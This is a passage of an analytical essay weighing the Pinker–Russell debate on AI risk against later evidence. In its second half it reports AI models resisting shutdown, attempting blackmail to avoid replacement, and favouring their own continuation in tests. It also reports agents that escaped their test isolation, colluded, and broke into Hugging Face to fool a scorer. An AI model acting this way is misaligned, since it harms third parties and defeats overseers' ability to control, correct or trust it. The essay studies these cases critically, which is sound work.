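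Pinker advised against building a doomsday computer, but Aaronson had less confidence in human restraint. He pointed out in his review that people did build nuclear weapons, for reasons that seemed morally impeccable at the time. He added that a dangerous AI would be harder to contain, because anyone could copy its code and a single such AI would be enough to cause a catastrophe.

### The millennium bug and modified crops

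In a February 2018 newspaper adaptation of his book, Pinker included annihilation by AI in the "21st-century version" of the Y2K bug. Programmers had long saved space by storing only the last two digits of the year. As 2000 approached, experts warned that computers would mistake it for 1900, and some people expected planes to fall from the sky. Companies and governments spent about $100 billion on repairs. Pinker, who was in New Zealand at midnight, telephoned his family to tell them nothing had happened. He compares the programmers who took credit for averting disaster to a salesman of elephant repellent.

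The Y2K rollover would have passed quietly whether the repairs had worked or there had been little to repair. Pinker chose the second explanation because countries and small businesses that hadn't prepared also came through. Comparing the prepared with the unprepared is the right approach, but the two groups differed in other ways. A small shop had few old programs to go wrong, and a country that made no effort of its own could still receive corrected software from foreign suppliers.

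Pinker also doubted that many programs did much arithmetic with the current year. Hospitals do it whenever they calculate a patient's age from her date of birth. In 2000 a computer in Sheffield got this wrong because of the Y2K bug, and more than 150 pregnant women received incorrect estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome. Pinker was right that planes did not fall from the sky, but the bug was real, and programmers fixed many serious cases because they had been warned. Torres found much the same account in Pinker's own source.

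His example of genetically modified crops is better, because the fear didn't follow a disaster. He told Russell that governments had overregulated or banned them out of worst-case fears, which had harmed nutrition and the environment. In 2016 the American National Academies of Sciences found no good evidence that modified crops on the market were riskier to eat than conventional ones. Scientists announced Golden Rice, which contains a source of vitamin A, in 2000, but the Philippines didn't approve it for farmers until 2021, and a court there stopped it in 2024. Fear held the technology back but didn't destroy it, as farmers elsewhere planted about 190 million hectares of modified crops in 2019.

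Russell answered Pinker about nuclear power but didn't mention genetically modified crops. He could have said that opponents of the crops often wanted a ban, whereas he wanted a better design for AI. Even so, a scientist who warns the public about a technology can't control what people then demand.

Pinker also gave grimmer examples of false alarms. He wrote that American fears of a nonexistent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off a nuclear arms race in the 1960s, and that the American government justified the 2003 invasion of Iraq by the uncertain possibility that Saddam Hussein was developing nuclear weapons. He added that people can worry about only so many things, and that those who think humanity is doomed may stop trying to help. Torres replies in *A Detailed Critique of One Section* with Bostrom's remark that the point is to take "a sober look at what could go wrong", not to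 wallow in gloom.

These costs are real, but *Enlightened Concerns of Tomorrow* points out that Pinker gives no way to weigh them against a possible catastrophe. The costs also depend on what those raising the alarm ask for. Iraq shows the danger of starting a war over an uncertain threat, but Russell was asking for research.

### What happened to nuclear power

Russell and Pinker both treated nuclear power as a cautionary tale. Russell wrote that the accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011 had severely curtailed the industry. Between 1991 and 2010, the world added about a tenth as much net capacity per year as it had just before Chernobyl. He concluded that if a technology's makers neglect its risks, its benefits will be lost as well.

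Pinker argued that fear of nuclear accidents had kept other countries from building reactors on the scale that France did. He told the Future of Life Institute that Three Mile Island killed nobody and that the deaths at Fukushima came from a botched evacuation. In his view, the real catastrophe was the failure to build more reactors, which would have gone a long way toward solving climate change.

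Russell's figure describes new construction, but he overstated it in the conversation by saying that Chernobyl had reduced the industry itself by a factor of ten or more. *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*, in the history magazine Origins, counts 420 working reactors worldwide in 1989 and 443 in 2019, so the industry stagnated but didn't collapse.

In the United States, much of the nuclear industry's trouble began before any of the three accidents. In *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause*, Koomey and Hultman (2011) found that about 40 percent of reactor cancellations came before 1979, and that utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

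The reasons were mostly economic. Demand for electricity had grown by about 7 percent a year until the early 1970s, but growth fell to about 3 percent after the oil shocks. Utilities usually aim for 15 to 20 percent more capacity than they need at peak times, but by 1975 they had 35 percent more. Interest rates then rose to about 20 percent, a heavy burden for builders who had to borrow for years before selling any power. Some builders had also started work with as little as a tenth of the design complete. Koomey and Hultman accept that the accident raised costs and delayed some plants, but they think these other causes together mattered more.

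Poberejsky and Gex (2024) disagree in *The effect of TMI on the electric grid*. They argue that Three Mile Island halted the growth of the American reactor fleet, and that a switch to nuclear power could have prevented 2.3 million premature deaths. They describe the country as on its way to 1,000 reactors by 2000, but utilities had been cancelling reactors for years before the 1979 accident, so that goal was already becoming unrealistic.

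The evidence about Chernobyl is more favorable to Russell. Makarin, Qian and Wang (2024), in *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power*, compared countries and found that growth in the number of nuclear plants fell immediately after 1986 and stayed low, mainly in democracies. Their paper is preliminary, however, and the timing is weaker evidence for the United States than it looks, because reactors begun in the 1970s were still opening in the 1980s, and so few had been ordered since that the total would soon have leveled off anyway.

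The accidents frightened people, so accidents and fear aren't really rival explanations. *The Electoral Consequences of Environmental Accidents* (Mehic, 2023) found that opposition to nuclear power rose in the parts of Sweden that received the most fallout from Chernobyl, mostly among voters who followed local news closely. Other people exploited the fear. According to Makarin and colleagues, British members of Parliament sponsored by mining unions became much more likely to speak against nuclear power after Chernobyl, though they showed no special interest in other questions of public safety. In the United States, donations from fossil fuel companies rose and were associated with more votes against nuclear power.

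Pinker is right that the reaction was out of proportion. Scientific American's *Chernobyl Didn't Kill Nuclear Power* reports that nuclear power appears safer than coal per unit of electricity, even counting the projected cancer deaths from Chernobyl. If coal plants had replaced America's 104 reactors in 2005, the extra pollution would have killed thousands of people a year. Makarin and colleagues estimate that the worldwide slowdown after Chernobyl led to the loss of 318 million years of life, a number they warn readers not to take literally. They also found that utilities kept old reactors running past their planned retirement and that such reactors have more accidents, so the fear of nuclear accidents made some of them more likely.

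None of this shows that engineers should have kept quiet. According to The Nation's *After Three Mile Island*, nuclear experts were calling meltdowns almost impossible just before the accident. Koomey and Hultman count the resulting loss of trust among the industry's lasting problems. The Chernobyl reactor had critical design flaws, which engineers corrected in others of its type only after it exploded. More candor before these accidents might have saved lives as well as the industry's reputation. A country could sensibly follow both Russell's advice and Pinker's, because Russell wanted designers to hear about dangers before an accident, while Pinker was complaining about how voters and governments behave afterward.

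### Toxic killer gerbils

Pinker's remaining objection was to the arithmetic of extinction risk. He told the Future of Life Institute that some proponents treat the loss from extinction as practically infinite, because it includes all the descendants people might have had. Any risk above zero then seems to justify any expense. By that reasoning, he said, humanity should also prepare for the evolution of "toxic killer gerbils" that nibble everyone to death. He feared that clever people would work on such problems instead of climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and Alzheimer's disease.

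Pinker was describing reasoning that proponents had actually used. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom estimated that the Earth could support at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Reducing the risk of extinction by a millionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives, or a hundred million. But proponents had also noticed the problem Pinker describes. Yudkowsky named it "Pascal's mugging" in 2007, after an imaginary stranger who demands five dollars and threatens to use magic powers to kill an unimaginable number of people if he doesn't get it. The victim has to pay if a big enough threat always outweighs its improbability.

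Russell asked Pinker to suppose that an industry was already breeding such gerbils by the billion, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars a year. Wouldn't Pinker want to know whether this was wise? This answers the gerbil comparison, because a disaster becomes more likely when an industry is working on the thing that could cause it, and nobody needs exotic mathematics to ask what the industry's product will do. Pinker replied that the money wasn't going into machines with a single goal and "the power to kidnap people". He was right that paying for AI isn't the same as paying for dangerous AI, so Russell still needs his arguments about objectives and control to connect the two.

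Proponents can also reply that the probability isn't tiny. The typical researcher in the AI Impacts surveys put it at 5 percent or more, and at anything near that level the argument no longer depends on distant descendants. Even a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of eight million lives, compared with the 1.25 million people a year who die in traffic accidents by Pinker's figure.

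Pinker had already explained why he distrusts such estimates. Nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the outcomes, so he calls a probability of .01 or .0001 for an unprecedented event "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". This is a good reason not to treat 5 percent as a measurement, and it applies equally to his own estimate, "infinitesimal". If nobody can tell a risk of one in a hundred from one in ten thousand, Pinker can't be sure that the risk from AI is small enough to ignore.

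His complaint about wasted talent depends instead on how much the research would reduce the risk. Research that doesn't reduce the risk saves nobody, however large the danger. Neither man estimated the reduction. But in 2015, Bostrom's institute and Yudkowsky's each had a budget of only about $1 million a year. Reducing a one-in-a-thousand risk by one part in ten thousand would save 800 lives in expectation, so research on that scale didn't have to achieve much to be worth its cost.

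## What later tests and incidents have shown

When Pinker and Russell debated in June 2020, no AI system could read a notice of its own shutdown and act on it. By 2025, researchers were giving commercial language models such notices to see how they would respond. In July 2026, AI agents (models that use software tools to work through many steps) broke into another company's systems, though no one had asked them to. This evidence bears on six claims that Pinker, LeCun and Russell made.

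| Claim | How it had fared by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Pinker: nobody would give an untested system real power | Weakened |
| Pinker: an intelligent machine will work out what people mean | Supported, but understanding didn't bring restraint |
| LeCun: a machine won't protect itself unless someone builds that in | Weakened, though clear instructions usually stop it |
| Russell: a capable machine will act against being switched off | Some support from artificial tests, otherwise untested |
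| Russell: testing before deployment won't be enough | Supported |
| Russell: early warnings would probably lead to strong restrictions | Supported as to the warnings, untested as to the restrictions |

Experiments are limited as evidence because their situations are invented, although the experimenter controls what the model reads and can repeat the run many times. Incidents have real consequences, but each happens only once, and outsiders depend on the company for the records.

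### Asking a model to shut down

In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, the philosopher Thorstad (2026) examines what he considers the most comprehensive test of shutdown resistance so far. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research gave thirteen models a list of math problems, and each model had to run a command to get the next problem. Partway through, the model received a message that the next use of the command would shut it down. The team counted it as resistance if the model still answered later problems. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs.

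The instructions told the models to finish the problems and gave them no reason to think shutdown would do anything except interrupt the work. When Schlatter's team added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the resistance rate fell to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 percent of runs when the instruction said to comply even if that interfered with the task. It resisted in 2 percent when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

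Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind repeated the test on three leading models in 2025. The resistance disappeared when they told the models that they could shut themselves down by continuing to request the next task. It also disappeared when they told the models that a more capable system was going to replace them and that this was the reason for the shutdown. If a wish to survive had caused the resistance, that explanation should have made it stronger.

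Thorstad adds that the test used a single task, which involved no serious harm, and that only Grok 4 kept resisting often after a plain instruction. He is right that such a test can't show what a machine would do during a catastrophe. Proponents can fairly reply that a person who needs to stop a machine in a hurry may not word the request well, and that a safeguard shouldn't depend on the wording. Thorstad partly agrees, since he wants developers to make sure shutdown requests are clear and come with reasons.

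### Blackmail and replacement

In Anthropic's best-known test, its model Claude Opus 4 read fictional emails implying that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study, *Agentic Misalignment*, which put sixteen models from several developers in similar situations. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted blackmail in 96 percent of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 did so in 80 percent.

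Anthropic had deliberately left the models almost no other way to avoid replacement, and it reported no such behavior in real use. A model might also treat the emails as a story and play the villain, so Anthropic had Claude Opus 4 consider whether the situation was real. The model chose blackmail in 55 percent of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5 percent of the runs in which it wrote that it was a test. This counts against the play-acting explanation. It also suggests that tests can mislead, because a model that behaves better when it recognizes a test will look safer than it is.

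In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues looked for inconsistency instead of threats. They wrote 1,000 scenarios in which a company could replace one AI system with another that scored slightly higher on average. Each model judged every scenario twice, once as the system already in use and once as its replacement. They counted how often a model rejected the upgrade in the first role and recommended it in the second. Thirteen of the 23 models did this in more than 40 percent of scenarios. The rate was 78 percent for a fast version of Grok 4 and 3.5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

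A lawyer who argues for whichever client hires her would get the maximum score on this measure, whether or not she cared about her own survival. The study shows that many models favor the side they have been given, but their recommendations were only text, and the "self" they favored was a role in a prompt. Models that reasoned longer before answering were usually less biased. The rate for Qwen3-30B, a Chinese model, was 77 percent in its ordinary version and 33 percent in its reasoning version. Omohundro's argument about instrumental goals suggests that better reasoning should increase the bias, since a better reasoner should see more clearly that it can't achieve anything after its removal.

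### Ordinary office work

Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, tried to make the tests less dramatic. They gave ten models seven routine computing jobs, each with an official procedure and a tempting shortcut. In one job, the agent has to save the results of a long computation before a cost-control system ends it. The official procedure is to store a copy and ask for an extension, and the shortcut is to disable the control. Each job had eight versions, which varied conditions such as whether anyone was watching, how much was at stake, and whether the official procedure worked.

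The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 percent. The rules allowed it in two of the eight versions, so this isn't exactly a rate of disobedience. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the cases, taking the shortcut in about 17 percent of their runs, compared with about 2 percent for the other eight models. Telling the models that success was critical had little effect. Blocking the official way raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points.

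This experiment is the most useful one for judging everyday risk because its tasks resemble what companies ask agents to do. The overall rate of misbehavior was low, which supports the skeptics. But agents were most likely to misbehave when that was the only way to reach their goal, as proponents had predicted.

LeCun was wrong if he meant that developers have to add self-preservation on purpose. Some models acted against being shut down, though there is no sign that any developer had deliberately added self-preservation. Training can create habits that nobody chose. These models learned from human writing, in which characters seldom want to die, and developers then rewarded them for finishing tasks. LeCun was right that an extra instruction often removes the problem. Russell's prediction was about a machine that plans ahead accurately and can carry out its plan, and none of these experiments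 gave such a machine a real off switch to disable.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 26 August, OpenAI published an account of the July 2026 incident, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own the same day, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). A researcher from another nonprofit, Redwood Research, worked with METR.

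In early July, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to attack a piece of software through one specified weakness. OpenAI meant to keep the agents off the internet and isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a place to leave messages for each other and posted more than 70,000 messages and files within five days. On 11 July, about 700 of the agents took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Roughly 95 percent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public.

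Many of the tasks were probably impossible. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of them, and those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed with each other. The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the right answers without solving the tasks. They held back because they had read that the scorer would also check how an agent had found its answer, so they set out to learn how the scorer worked and how to fool it.

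METR judged that this was the main reason for the attack. It had an AI model sort the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. About 60 seemed mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or in records of other agents' attempts. Earlier reports, including one by Fortune (2026), had said that the agents were looking for answers, and OpenAI still calls the search for solutions a primary driver. The two motives overlap, since the record of an earlier attempt might reveal both an answer and something about the scoring. Either way, the attack was pointless, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check the method and the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they already had.

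METR's findings have unusual limitations. OpenAI chose which dates METR investigated and could remove confidential details, though METR says its report notes any removals important to the conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models. It couldn't question the research model, and the transcripts were so long that it had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read most of them. METR found no sign that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied in its analysis, but wasn't confident it would have noticed.

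### They understood the instructions

The July agents understood what their users meant, as Pinker had expected an intelligent machine to do. Their instructions told them to use only the specified weakness, and METR found no agent that thought attacking Hugging Face was part of the task. One wrote that the user had authorized an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face. Another acknowledged that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

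This is very close to Russell's answer to Brooks, that a machine may be well aware of the trouble it causes and carry on. The agents' understanding did sometimes restrain them. A few refused to join, and one called the attack "clearly unethical". Among the agents using stolen access, one proposed sending a polite email to ask a dataset's owner for access. Another vetoed the idea because it would mean manipulating a real person, and the first agent dropped it. METR found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

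Pinker's theory also leaves out *whose* intentions the machine should follow. One agent stopped after writing that it shouldn't do unauthorized harm to real systems. A second agent then posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission. OpenAI had trained its models to cooperate with other agents on some tasks, and it suspects that this training led to the unauthorized cooperation.

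### Dangerous during the test

In the conversation that the Future of Life Institute published in 2020, Pinker said that engineers should "test the living daylights out of any system" before giving it control of anything. He thought that doing otherwise was so obviously stupid that nobody needed a warning against it. OpenAI was following this advice in July. It was testing its models' abilities in an environment that it had also tested, and it hadn't decided to give the research model power over anything outside that environment.

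Pinker assumed that AI systems would be tested before they had power. But testing whether a model can break into computers requires letting it try, and this model was able to attack real companies before anyone had finished measuring its abilities. OpenAI had also left out protections that its customers' versions had, and its monitoring system, which reads a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, wasn't running during these tests. This was a much more ordinary mistake than the idiocy Pinker had in mind, which makes it more likely to happen again.

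Russell had doubted that tests could show much about a very capable machine. The incident supports his conclusion, partly for a different reason: the danger came from the test itself.

OpenAI's findings also support Pinker's case. When the models ran with the instructions and software used in the public ChatGPT, their tendency to attack computer systems during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Both figures come from OpenAI, which made the mistake and improved its monitoring with hindsight. But they suggest that familiar engineering precautions can help a great deal if engineers use them.

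### A poor fit with the standard model

Today's language models fit Russell's standard model only in part. A language model first learns to predict text, which gives it no goal in the outside world. Developers then train it by reinforcement learning, which follows the standard model because they define a reward and training changes the language model toward whatever earns more of it. After training, as LeCun pointed out in 2019, the reward no longer guides the model directly, although habits the reward produced may remain.

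Such habits probably mattered in July. During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found that agents increasingly searched for hidden files and scoring code, and that training had reinforced this behavior. The agents later wrote at length about satisfying a scorer, although evaluations ordinarily measure a model without rewarding it.

Some of them did behave like Russell's optimizers. One agent planned an experiment on the scorer but called it off after estimating that the experiment was more likely to spoil its own task than to help. Others knowingly wrecked their own runs to gather information for the group. One that had been persuaded to end its run early wrote "Sacrifice rational" after noting that its own chances were perhaps already near zero.

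These agents behaved much like Pinker's bee, which dies for its colony. They showed little attachment to their own survival, which supports LeCun, but they did protect the project. One agent that was running short of computing time handed its notes to a newly started agent with the same task, which went on to direct the work of hundreds of others. Russell's coffee robot has a single off switch, but stopping one of these agents wouldn't have stopped the rest. The attack faded only after a large share of the runs ended at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons METR couldn't determine.

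### Warnings and pauses

Russell told Pinker in 2020 that people would probably get "some early warnings" before superintelligent AI could destroy them. He thought that if they couldn't work out how to prevent that, they would probably put "very strong restrictions" on further development.

OpenAI had several warnings before the break-in. In late May, one of its teams saw agents leaving messages and reaching the internet. On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down an internal service. Security staff made repairs, and testing resumed within days because the leaders handling the outage hadn't understood what the agents' messages meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had "missed and failed to act on" several such signs. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the break-in began and the same day that agents gained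 control of one of its research clusters.

OpenAI responded more strongly after that. It locked away the research model, moved staff to safety work, and paused reinforcement learning on the models it meant to release. On 26 August, it said that its largest planned training run remained on hold and that some other research was slowly resuming. It now requires monitoring of the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol when the model uses tools in reinforcement learning or an evaluation. Under another new rule, staff should pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

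The Decoder reported that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. According to METR, Anthropic had also described agents that escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and, ideally, to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones.

OpenAI says its response to the break-in came at significant cost and delayed its research. This is evidence against the view that developers ignore every warning, but OpenAI imposed these restrictions on itself and can lift them. Russell was talking about what people would do if they couldn't find a way to prevent disaster. OpenAI believes better monitoring and training can prevent the next incident, so nobody yet knows whether he was right.

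### From a break-in to an existential risk

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" that showed losing control of AI had become possible. OpenAI did lose control of some agents for days. For the risk to be existential, the machines would also have to do damage that people could never repair, and keep doing it after people tried to stop them.

The July agents didn't come near that. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, told Fortune that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. The agents often got in one another's way and never found a general method of fooling the scorer. When Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, some wrote that they would wait. More worryingly, others kept attacking OpenAI's own systems for six more days.

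Thorstad also argues that proponents who infer an existential threat from the usefulness of survival must show that a machine would resist shutdown even when its actions were leading to catastrophe. A machine may have several goals, including some concern for people, and a catastrophe would get in the way of many goals. For example, an agent that wants to pass a test needs the test to take place. Proponents can answer that this protects people only as long as machines depend on them, and that a more capable system might not.

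The incident is good evidence for some of the premises in Russell's argument. Capable machines went beyond what they had been told to do even though they understood the instructions, and the people in charge noticed late. The incident is much weaker evidence of how far such machines would go. METR's investigation didn't cover whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances.

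## Where the proponents gave ground

Proponents conceded more to the skeptics than the tone of the quarrel suggests. In some cases they changed the argument itself. In others they only ranked AI lower among the things to worry about, or admitted that an ally had presented the case badly. The people who made several of these concessions have since changed their minds.

### What Russell took from Brooks and Pinker

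Russell makes the most important concession in the chapter where he rejects nearly everything else the skeptics said. After answering Brooks and Pinker on whether an intelligent machine would misread its goals, he writes that their objections contain "useful clues". Suppose a machine changed the color of the sky as a side effect of another project and carried on despite everyone's complaints. People would find that stupid, as Pinker says. Russell thinks this is because people notice when others are upset and usually want to avoid upsetting them, even over something they hadn't known anyone cared about. They care about one another's preferences and know they don't fully understand them.

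Russell wants to build both traits into machines like Robbie, the robot from the off-switch game, who serves Harriet without being sure what she wants. Robbie treats an order as evidence of her wishes and asks when he isn't sure. If she tells him to make paperclips, he will think she probably wants him to use the metal rod on the table and is very unlikely to want him to use the whole planet.

In his review on Slate Star Codex, Alexander illustrates this change with a robot whose reward is hearing "thank you". Under the standard model, a weak robot takes out the trash to hear the words, but a strong one can get far more reward by holding its owner at gunpoint and making her repeat them. Russell's robot treats the words as evidence that it has done what she wanted. Forced thanks aren't evidence of that, so the robot gains nothing by threatening her.

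This brings Russell much closer to Pinker than either man's rhetoric suggests. Pinker had said that intelligence includes working out what a speaker means, and Russell's machine is designed to do that. Russell didn't get the idea from his critics, since he had co-written the off-switch game paper a year before Brooks's essay. But he admitted that their intuition about stupid machines reflected a real omission in his own field. In the fourth edition of their textbook, published in 2020, Russell and Norvig no longer assume that a machine knows its true objective. Russell and Pinker still disagree about whether engineers will build in this concern for people as a matter of course or will have to change how they design AI.

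Russell's smaller concessions in the chapter include some sympathy for human–machine teams and for the view that research is hard to restrain. He knew of no plausible rule for restricting work on general-purpose AI, so his main remedy in 2019 was to redesign it.

### Face to face in 2020

In the conversation the Future of Life Institute published in June 2020, Russell agreed with Pinker that intelligence isn't a single scale. He also admitted that nobody had a good definition of *general* intelligence. Most attempts, he said, amount to calling humans general because they can do everything humans can do.

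Russell described what would have to improve. A Go program sees the whole board, knows all the rules, and chooses among a couple of hundred legal moves for a couple of hundred turns. A person sees only a little of the world and has to learn its rules along the way. A person also has about 600 muscles, each of which could in principle move about ten times a second, so a plan that lasts many years can involve trillions of tiny actions. Researchers make progress by removing the restrictions of games like Go while trying to keep the quality of play. If they removed all of them, they would have a machine that made better real-world decisions than people. Russell called this "conceivable" but said he wasn't necessarily calling it plausible.

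That is a modest claim from Russell, who had just written a book about the danger. He did answer Pinker's complaint that people could replace "superintelligence" with "magic" and their sentences would read the same, by listing the abilities a machine would need. He didn't show that anyone could build all of those abilities.

Russell also conceded that some of the fears in the existential-risk community are "nonphysical". His example was a machine that could predict what you would be saying at a particular millisecond a hundred years from now, which he called complete nonsense. This partly granted Pinker's point about the need for experiments, which Russell's chapter had not addressed. But he gave up only the most extreme version of the fear, and a machine could do great damage without being able to predict the future so precisely.

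He made what sounds like a larger concession when he said he didn't find it "particularly plausible" that superintelligent AI would destroy humanity. He compared himself and Pinker to two people who both expect sunny weather tomorrow but disagree about how to make sure of it. But his optimism about AI depended on people noticing and acting on warnings, so Pinker couldn't use it as a reason to stop warning them.

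Pinker conceded some points in return. "Perhaps I have overestimated the common sense of the AI community," he said, and perhaps researchers did need a warning against building a "superoptimizer", a machine that pursues its objective by any means. He agreed that such a machine would be a menace if it had a single goal. By the end he thought he and Russell agreed about most things in AI, though he still found the word "existential" unhelpful.

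He hedged the remark about common sense and immediately added that floods and forced cancer experiments were far from reasonable failure modes. But the remark matters more than he suggested, because Pinker's case depended on engineers avoiding these mistakes on their own. If they may need the warning, Russell was right to give it, even if his examples were too exotic.

### Aaronson's mammoth

Aaronson conceded a point of emphasis in 2018 when he ranked AI below more ordinary dangers. He wrote that we would be lucky to survive until AI becomes our worst problem. But he was far gloomier than Pinker, and expected climate change and authoritarian governments to do terrible damage first. He compared Pinker's graphs to an imagined book from 1923, before the Holocaust, that showed how much life had improved for Europe's Jews.

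Aaronson also accepted parts of Pinker's case about intelligence. He agreed that brains contain many special-purpose abilities, such as a cat's hunting instincts or a child's gift for learning language. But he thought there was clearly also a general ability to solve problems, and that Isaac Newton had more of it than an ordinary fool, who had more than a chicken. Newton's brain had to fit through a birth canal and run on the food available to his ancestors. Aaronson doubted that it came anywhere near the limits set by physics, so he didn't regard removing such constraints as a minor technical matter.

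He then pointed out that two of Pinker's arguments are in tension. Pinker says that intelligence is a set of tools separate from motives, and also that a truly intelligent machine wouldn't pursue an insane goal. But if the tools are separate from the motives, people could easily end up with powerful tools serving a goal that looks insane. Pinker can reply that understanding people is one of the tools, but this doesn't remove the danger, because that tool can be missing or its owner can use it badly.

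Aaronson gave ground on how quickly a brilliant machine could become dangerous. Pinker had argued that even such a machine would need factories, raw materials and human cooperation. Aaronson imagined a mammoth arguing in the same way that the first human hunters may be clever, but cleverness is only one advantage and mammoths are much bigger. He wrote that the mammoth would have been right in the short term, because intelligence doesn't magically turn into spears. But over ten thousand to a million years, depending on when one starts counting, humans became a catastrophe for wild animals.

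Comparing AI to early humans, and people to mammoths, supports Pinker's view of how fast things might happen and the proponents' view of how they might end. The comparison is loose, though. An AI would start with human science and industry, so it could move much faster than early humans did. But unlike mammoths, which had no say in how humans turned out, people design AI and can decide what to connect it to.

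Some skeptics expect a good AI to protect people from bad ones, as LeCun suggested the following year. Aaronson thought that anyone who plans for this has nearly joined those who worry about AI risk.

Yudkowsky was less forgiving. In a comment under the review, he called Pinker's reasoning about AI "horrifically bad" and said he could no longer trust Pinker on subjects he didn't already know about. He agreed with Pinker's humanism but thought, rightly, that being on the same side shouldn't excuse a bad argument. Readers who find careless work in one chapter have reason to check the others. But Aaronson also disliked the few pages on AI and still agreed with the facts in the rest of the book.

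### Admirers with one complaint

Chace had written a book about AI risk, yet he highly recommended *Enlightenment Now*. He valued it as an attack on populism, which he called possibly the most important political movement of the day and certainly the most dangerous. He also assumed that Pinker had listed Russell among the skeptics by mistake, not out of mischief.

Chace conceded that many AI researchers didn't see superintelligence as a near-term risk, but said very few denied it was a serious possibility within a century or two. That was too strong, since a quarter of the AI fellows in Etzioni's 2016 poll had answered "never". Chace also mocked as "bizarre" Pinker's claim that driving a car is an easier engineering problem than unloading a dishwasher. That claim has held up rather well. By 2025, driverless taxis were carrying paying passengers in several American cities, while robots that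 could unload a dishwasher were still mostly demonstrations.

Effective altruists who reviewed the book reacted similarly. One strongly endorsed about half of it, advised caution with another quarter, and thought the pages on AI felt rushed. The reviewer also came away slightly less worried about nuclear war. Another effective altruist listened to Pinker discuss AI with the podcaster Sam Harris, who was worried about AI, and thought Pinker sounded much more nuanced and reasonable.

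The proponents didn't dispute Pinker's graphs of falling poverty and disease. They could concede this without weakening their own case, because a long record of progress doesn't show whether a new kind of machine would be safe.

### Deepfakes and radicalization

Proponents also criticized each other. Scott Alexander was uneasy about the chapter of *Human Compatible* on the misuse of existing AI, though he called Russell's later chapter on the skeptics the highlight of the book. He admired how Russell showed that a bad argument would also prove something absurd. Alexander Turner, who blogs as TurnTrout, wrote that Russell "straightforwardly debunks common objections".

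On Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander complained that Russell described present harms in terrifying terms and then added, more quietly, that studies didn't quite support the claims. Deepfakes (realistic forged videos) had been around for a couple of years, and Alexander thought the worst result so far was some teenagers making pornography. People had long been able to forge photographs and documents, so he didn't see why forged videos should be the end of truth. He was also unimpressed by claims that automation was already destroying jobs, that algorithms were more biased than people, and that social media was radicalizing the young.

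Alexander was too relaxed about deepfakes. Deeptrace had reported in 2019 that 96 percent of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the consent of the women in it. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong sent criminals about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of his colleagues.

His argument about radicalization was stronger. He cited research suggesting that YouTube's recommendations didn't push viewers toward extremes, though he noted that the research hadn't covered older versions of the algorithm. During the 2020 American election, Andrew Guess and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months instead of the usual algorithmic one. They reported in *Science* in 2023 that this didn't significantly change how polarized those users were. Three months may be too short to undo years of influence,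 but the result doesn't fit the simple claim that the algorithm makes people extreme.

Russell used social media as his main present-day example of a machine with a bad objective. He told Pinker that these simple algorithms "learn to manipulate our brains" to optimize that objective. If they have only a weak effect on users, he loses a vivid example that would have convinced many readers, though his argument about more capable machines doesn't depend on it.

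Russell conceded some ground to Pinker on autonomous weapons, a present harm. Pinker said in 2020 that critics of these weapons should compare them with ordinary bombs and guns, which have killed millions. Russell saw some truth in this. He had found it odd when Human Rights Watch, which exists because of the awful things soldiers do, began to defend human soldiers against machines. He objected instead to the scale of the killing, since one truckload of autonomous weapons could kill a million people without an army to carry them.

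Alexander worried that exaggeration would hurt the cause later, because by 2040 people might dismiss warnings about superintelligence from the same scientists who had once panicked about deepfakes. He joked that society never punishes anyone for being wrong, so exaggerating probably had no downsides, but it still gave him an "ick" reaction. The commenter Zack M. Davis told him to listen to that reaction. Davis argued that besides protecting an author's reputation, honesty lets readers weigh the arguments that actually convinced the author against everything else they know.

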